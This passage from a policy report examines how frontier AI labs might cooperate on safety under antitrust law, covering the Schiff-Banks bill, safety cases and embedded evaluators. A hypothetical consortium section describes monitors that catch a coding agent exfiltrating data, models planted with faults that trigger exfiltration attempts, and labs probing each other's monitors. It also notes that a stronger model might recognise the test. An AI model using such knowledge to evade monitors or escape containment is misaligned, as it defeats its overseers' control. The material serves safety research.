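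American courts have been reluctant to weigh that kind of argument. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and told the society to take the argument to Congress. Labs that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is unsafe would face the same objection. Hovenkamp allows that a powerful enough threat might overcome the courts' resistance, but no company could rely on that when signing an agreement.

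Regulators have twice accused carmakers of crossing this boundary. Hovenkamp cites a 1969 ruling in a case where the US Justice Department accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation on this technology was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software.

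A company may slow down on its own because a unilateral decision is not an agreement. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would do so. The legal risk begins if several labs make their plans depend on one another's.

An antitrust suit filed in September 2026 alleges that such a slowdown agreement exists. To get past the first stage, plaintiffs in US antitrust cases need facts that suggest an actual agreement, because companies may behave alike just by watching one another. Public calls for caution are weak evidence of an agreement, though they can help explain other evidence, such as private messages. The White House accord is an agreement, but its dated commitments concern auditors, staff, controls and board meetings, and none limits how fast a company can train models.

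The government's role in the accord would not settle the antitrust question either. The chairman of the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so an FTC case over the accord is unlikely for now. But private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also sue, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' knowledge or approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

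### The Schiff-Banks bill

In July 2026 US Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which aims to give AI companies more legal certainty. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead the effort in the House.

The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- a hostile state steals, copies or weaponises an AI system in a way that seriously threatens national security;
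- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure;
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down;
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a system, including by copying its abilities through mass questioning, in a way that creates such risks or benefits a hostile state.

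Under the bill, labs could therefore share a virology test or a collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The bill usually would not cover a test of whether chatbots encourage delusions, nor would it cover most of the work done by the other consortia in this report, such as measuring how well a car detects pedestrians. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to that work and would probably allow it.

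The bill contains two exemptions. The first lets organisations exchange information or assistance (which can mean software, hardware, data or staff) about a covered risk without telling anyone in advance. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, but they must first send the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so a slowdown could start as soon as they send the notice.

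Under both exemptions, companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, no more than an insubstantial part of the action may have another purpose. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls against using it for anything else.

If someone sues, the companies bear the burden of proving that they more likely than not met the conditions. For example, two labs might delay a model for three months because tests show that it can write attack software, and a customer might sue them. If internal emails show that the labs also welcomed the delay because it postponed a price war, they might lose the protection. Even then, the customer would have to prove an antitrust violation under the normal rules.

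The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop an action that violates antitrust law. The exemption does not protect the companies from such an order if they fail to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the government shows that their action would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, a delay by the most careful labs might increase those risks if it let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

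In a fact sheet with the same title as the bill, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff says that price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation stay illegal. However, the bill's list of practices that remain forbidden applies only to the information-sharing exemption. Price-fixing would still be hard to defend as a way of delaying a dangerous model, because of the exclusive-purpose test. Boycotts are less clear, because several labs and cloud providers could agree to limit the use of one rival's model and describe that as reducing a covered risk. Applying the list to both exemptions would rule out such boycotts, but Congress would have to word it carefully, since any joint delay also restricts output.

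Secrecy is another weakness. The Justice Department must withhold the notices from the public and may use them only when seeking an injunction. Some confidentiality makes sense, because a notice could describe a dangerous ability that nobody has fixed. But customers and competitors might never learn that the largest labs had agreed to hold back a product, which would make the agreement hard for them to challenge. The department could be allowed to publish a short summary without the technical details.

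Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Who should set the rules

In a fact sheet, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff argues that legal uncertainty discourages companies from working together on threat assessments, tests and safeguards. Its main evidence concerns distillation. Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google supports the bill, as do Encode AI, an advocacy group, and several trade associations. The fact sheet shows that distillation attacks are real, but it does not name a joint test that the labs abandoned on legal advice. It also contains little about the right to agree to a slowdown, which would change existing law far more than the right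 to share information.

Meserole testified that the Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation. That is better evidence of deterrence, though he represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. Distillation is also a harder case than a safety test, because protecting a model from copying protects its owner's sales too, and a plan to block suspicious customers could easily become a way to block competitors.

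Existing antitrust law seems adequate for joint work on test methods. Labs can register a joint project under the 1984 Act, or ask the Justice Department whether it would object to their plan. A favourable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so some legal risk remains, but carmakers and drug companies work under similar risk. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement without a new exemption, although the agreement took a year to prepare. A narrow law on information sharing could save some of that time. It would be more useful in an emergency, when labs have days to warn one another, than for research planned over several years.

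According to Hovenkamp, former FTC chair Lina Khan believes that existing law, the courts or the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes after the harm. If it worked well enough, he argues, there would be little reason for the many organisations that set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices. Both can be partly right, because liability gives companies a reason to avoid harm and a standard specifies what they need to check before release.

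Critics of self-regulation worry more about what the labs will agree on than about whether they may cooperate. Established companies could write rules that suit their own products, raise costs for newcomers and let politicians put off legislation. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would regulate dangerous models while the labs build private oversight systems. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who fails a model risks losing the client. Certification by the Authority would be a weak safeguard if the same companies controlled the Authority.

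Others see self-regulation as progress. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House commitments in many ways a positive step but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitments "a start" after the September meeting. That is fair, as long as the companies do not treat the commitments as a reason to oppose stronger measures.

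By December, several members of Congress were proposing that the government set or enforce the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise the testing of advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
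| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act himself, so he evidently does not see cooperation between labs as a substitute for regulation. MONITOR and FRONTIER could give the Authority a role, since someone has to develop the tests that independent verifiers use. The Authority would have a smaller role under the SAFE AI Act.

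A government limit on development would also avoid much of the antitrust problem. If a regulator orders every lab to stay below a certain rate of progress, each lab can comply without agreeing to anything with its rivals. The regulator also has more reason to consider public safety than the labs do when they negotiate a slowdown among themselves. The regulator could still choose a bad limit or rely too heavily on the labs for technical advice.

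The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, which would be quick, those measures would start around the end of 2028. The Authority could have standards ready well before then if it launches on schedule. Hashim and colleagues note that only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and so far just one of them is a Republican.

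## Whether the sector model fits frontier labs

Frontier labs lack shared assurance methods, as carmakers and drug companies once did, but the labs' product has fewer limits on its use and changes much faster. The table compares the labs' joint work with the earlier cases.

| Case | Funder | Rivals involved | Shared test object | Main output | Route to acceptance | Time taken | Evidence for impact |
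|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI Absicherung | German ministry (almost half), partners | Three carmaker groups, several sensor suppliers | Pedestrian detector | Safety argument, about 80 measures | Intended for ISO/PAS 8800; influence unproven | 36 months | Partners' own reports |
| PEGASUS and successors | German government, partners | Carmakers and suppliers | Traffic scenarios | Scenario-based test method | Possible influence on ISO 34502 | Several projects since 2016 | Partners' own papers |
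| Safety First white paper | The companies | 11 companies, including Audi, BMW and Daimler | None | Shared principles | ISO/TR 4804, then ISO/TS 5083 | Almost six years to the first requirements | Matching structure in ISO's text |
| safe.trAIn | German ministry, EU, partners | Three TÜV companies, but one train maker | Driverless regional train | ODD taxonomy, architecture | Two DIN DKE SPECs | 39 months | Partners' own reports, published specifications |
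| Confiance.ai | French state, companies | Few | Six industrial use cases at first | General method and tools | An association that contributes to standards bodies | 45 months | Partners' own accounts |
| PSTC kidney markers | Mostly companies, through their laboratory work | 16 drug companies | Rats given known poisons | Seven urine markers | Qualification by two drug agencies | Two years for rats, ten more for people | Regulators' decisions |
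| SEMATECH | US Defense Department (about half), members | 14 chipmakers | Suppliers' machines | Equipment tests, cost model | Use by members | Nine years with federal money | Outside studies, which disagree |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Six companies | None | Reports on current practice, jailbreak scale | None documented | Since July 2023 | Its own reports |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Each lab | Two labs | Each other's released models | Two sets of results | None | One summer | The labs' own reports |
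| AILuminate | MLCommons | Labs did not have to take part | Publicly available systems | Graded benchmark | MLCommons' own mapping to an ISO standard | Ongoing | MLCommons' own results |

The results that can be traced most clearly to a standard or a regulator were finished texts sent to a particular recipient. The white paper went to ISO, and the kidney application went to the drug agencies. Public funding does not explain which results got that far. The companies behind the white paper apparently paid for it themselves, and an ISO document still uses its structure. KI Absicherung was publicly funded, but nobody can trace a clause in a standard to it.

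The times are less comparable than they look. Several drug companies already had candidate markers when the kidney group formed, so its two years cover only the last part of that work. There is also little evidence of impact. The agencies' decisions show that regulators trusted the markers, but nothing in the table shows that a consortium prevented accidents or injuries.

### Six conditions for transfer

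The kidney consortium worked under very favourable conditions. Its markers had a limited use, a common test object and a reference that both sides broadly accepted. Regulators were waiting for the results, the biology of rat kidneys stayed the same, and publishing the data did not help attackers. Frontier labs can meet some of these conditions if they choose their subject carefully.

A general-purpose model has no natural operational design domain, since the same model may help a pupil with homework and administer a company's servers. But a lab can set boundaries for one use of the model, such as training it in an environment with no internet connection. The claim that no data leaves that environment means the same thing whether the model is weak or strong, although it is harder to uphold for a strong model.

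Labs are unlikely to give rivals their unreleased models, so the model they test together would probably have to be open-weight. OpenAI did something similar with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. It tried to retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Few outsiders could have repeated such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method and results, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is a good precedent for joint work on a method, though OpenAI alone decided which advice to take.

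Some questions about AI have an agreed ground truth. For example, a network log can show whether data left a computer. Reviewers have more trouble agreeing on what a model's abilities imply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to confidential data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The threshold left room for disagreement even though Anthropic had written it itself.

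Regulators have started to ask labs for documents. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But neither the law nor the code includes anything like the drug agencies' qualification of test methods. The planned Standards Authority could approve methods for its members, but the labs would then be approving their own methods.

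Pace is the condition that frontier AI most clearly fails to meet. KI Absicherung ran for 36 months, and its task of detecting pedestrians did not change in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A consortium that started on the day of the launch and followed KI Absicherung's timetable would have had its data pipeline due in month 9, at about the time Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup.

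Progress also seems to be speeding up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on one capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). At that rate, a 36-month project would span nearly six years of progress at the old speed. METR's estimate for models from all developers is 1.4.

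Labs would get more lasting value from sharing a procedure for building new tests and checking them for errors than from sharing a fixed list of questions. A test of ability such as ARC-AGI-3 stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%, but labs can still use the procedure to build new tests.

The last condition is that members can share results safely. A collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers in a way that images of pedestrians would not. Labs also worry that sharing results will help their competitors advance. METR wrote a separate report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI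 developers". There is a commercial reason to do this and, for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, a safety reason as well, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

Methods for containing a model and detecting its escape attempts meet most of these conditions, but not those concerning pace and a waiting regulator. Methods for judging whether a model is trustworthy in general meet almost none of them.

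### OpenAI adopts safety cases

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of safety cases to the training stage, where containment matters most. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

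OpenAI went further in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

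Under the 2025 rules described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff wrote one report on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and another on its safeguards. A safety case would build on this practice by connecting the two reports with an explicit argument that the safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do.

A carmaker writes a safety case for a finished design in a stated use, but a safety case for a training run has to cover a final model that does not exist yet, while its abilities are still changing. The reviewers also belong to OpenAI or its foundation, whereas a carmaker has to convince an outside assessor. If other labs adopt the format, each could still choose its own tests and limits, and nobody could compare the results. A joint project could set shared tests and limits.

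### A hypothetical consortium

**This project is an illustration, and all its details and figures are invented.** Four frontier labs and a public institute spend 18 months developing one safety-case method. Their test object is a coding agent built on an open-weight model. The top claim is that the agent cannot send data out of its isolated environment without being caught and stopped. It rests on three sub-claims:

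- the monitor misses no more than 1% of attempts to send data out;
- it raises a false alarm in no more than one in 10,000 ordinary tasks;
- the system halts the agent within 60 seconds of an alarm.

The limit on false alarms matters as much as the limit on misses. With a limit of one in 10,000, a lab that runs a million tasks a day would get up to 100 false alarms, which a small team could check. At one in 100, it would get 10,000 a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

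The contract sets a budget of $30 million, half of it public money. Each lab pays in proportion to its revenue, up to a cap, and lends five engineers, named in the contract, for at least nine months. The method, the scoring software and the worked safety case are open to everyone. Successful escape techniques go only to members and approved assessors. The institute decides what is too dangerous to publish and must report how many results it has withheld, so a lab cannot cite security to hide embarrassing results. Members keep the rights to know-how they bring in. The contract does not address when anyone may train or release a model, which avoids the riskiest area of antitrust law.

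The institute starts work on the data four months before the labs arrive. It writes 4,000 coding tasks and keeps half of them secret. It also makes 24 altered copies of the model. Twelve have a planted fault that makes them try to send out a dummy file under certain conditions, and the other twelve have harmless changes. Only the institute knows which are which.

Each lab builds a monitor and writes a safety case for it. Another lab then tries to get past the monitor and looks for gaps in the safety case. All four labs also run the same monitor on the same tasks to see whether they get the same results. Finally, the institute runs every monitor on the secret tasks and the altered models.

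| Month | What has to be ready |
|---|---|
| 2 | Top claim, numerical limits and structure of the argument |
| 6 | Each lab's monitor and first safety case |
| 9 | Results of the labs' tests of one another's monitors |
| 12 | The institute's tests; first draft of a standard |
| 15 | Repeat of the main tests on a newer open-weight model |
| 18 | Final text, software and results, including failures |

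A standards body attends from the start and receives the first draft in month 12. Its full committee, which includes developers of open-weight models and people with no stake in the labs, may change the limits. The consortium sets aside money to pay an editor and host the data for two years after the project ends. It also asks a regulator for a narrow decision that labs may rely on the method as evidence of containment during training. That decision would lapse with each new generation of models unless someone repeated the main tests.

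### Where it would probably fail

The contract, data and cross-testing look feasible, because most of the parts have precedents in the earlier cases. The numerical limits are more doubtful. KI Absicherung never set any, and the four labs might well replace 1% with a word like "appropriate" by month 6, especially if one of them already knows its monitor would fail.

Tests with the planted faults would also justify less confidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a monitor catches all of 300 attempts to send out the file. If the attempts were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such attempts. But the attempts come from only 12 faulty models, and a monitor that catches one attempt by a model will probably catch the others. If each fault counts as a single test, catching all 12 shows with the same confidence only that the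 monitor misses no more than about 22% of such faults (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22). The 22% bound also assumes that the planted faults resemble accidental ones.

The most serious weakness is that results from the open-weight model may not apply to the labs' own models. A stronger model might recognise the test or find a way out that the open-weight model could not. The labs would have to repeat the tests on their internal models, and outsiders would have to trust the labs' reports.

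Adoption would probably be slow too, as it was with the carmakers' white paper. A committee could publish sooner if a regulator had asked for the text, but no regulator has offered to accept such a method.

### Arguments for and against

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, made an early case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than is good for society, and recommended joint research as one remedy. In their view, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone cooperates and suffer when nobody does. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting others who cooperate.

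A lab's decision to cooperate can depend heavily on how much it would lose by cooperating alone. In a small example with invented payoffs, two labs each gain 4 if both join a project and 0 if neither does. A lab that stays out while its rival joins gains 3, and one that joins alone loses 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival joins, joining is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) and staying out is worth 3*p*, so joining is better if *p* is above 50%. If a lab that joins alone loses 6 instead of 1, *p* must be above 86%. Lending five engineers is like the case with the smaller loss, and pausing a training run is like the case with the larger one. Rivals that distrust each other should therefore find joint assurance research much easier than a joint slowdown.

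In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined proposals for cooperation, mainly under EU competition law. They found that several proposals were in tension with competition law and suggested ways to reduce that tension. Their findings are a reason to design joint projects carefully, but not to avoid them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a larger, publicly backed "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The main difficulties it identifies are that the project could draw safety researchers away from the labs with the most advanced models, and that the labs might not grant enough access. The hypothetical consortium avoids the first problem by borrowing engineers for a limited time, but only partly avoids the second.

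Labs themselves have recently called for governments to play a larger role. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. It also favours combining collective action among labs with government measures to control the pace of development. In another proposal, OpenAI wants labs to show that adequate safeguards are in place before they pass agreed capability thresholds, beginning with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not specify the exact threshold or how a lab would pass the check. A consortium could work out how a lab would pass, since that is a question of assurance methods.

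One objection to public funding is that frontier labs can afford this research themselves. Irwin and Klenow made a similar case against subsidising SEMATECH. The objection is much stronger against paying the labs' engineers than against paying the public institute, whose secret tests are useful only if the labs do not control them. In the illustration, it would make sense to spend the whole public half of the funding on the institute.

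Another objection is that labs might train their models and monitors to pass the shared tests, or present consortium membership as proof of safety. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing the tests regularly would make training to the tests harder, but each lab would still need some tests of its own.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have meanwhile chosen a quicker arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside one company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had been working there since August. Bot Mutiny reports that in eleven weeks they held about 15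 interviews and examined internal data.

A team like this can examine models that a consortium would never see, and it can publish before those models are obsolete. But Anthropic's redactions left readers without most of the evidence that mattered to METR. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. That is much better than removing evidence without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

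OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab), and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This looks like an improvement on the sample contract terms that OpenAI released a year earlier, which required its written approval before assessors published anything.

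OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work.

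Apollo soon complained about those limits. Its head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

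The programme had drawn criticism before this dispute. Safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that Sam Altman had in September pledged employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). A company that invites evaluators can narrow their task later, whereas a consortium agreement normally fixes the work and each partner's rights in advance.

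Embedded evaluators do not automatically produce comparable results, because each lab negotiates its own scope. METR showed one way around this when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluator access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies did not have to show one another anything, and the assessment period was one month instead of 36. A consortium could give such an evaluator a tested method, and the evaluator could then check whether the method still works on the internal models.

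Funding for assessments is unsettled. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but labs provide access and free use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, which are working together, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). That averages at least $200 million a year each, roughly SEMATECH's entire annual budget, unadjusted for inflation. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluations may feel less secure.

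*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled fund, the labs would have to agree on who chooses the evaluators, what the evaluators may see and who may use their methods. A consortium agreement settles largely the same questions.
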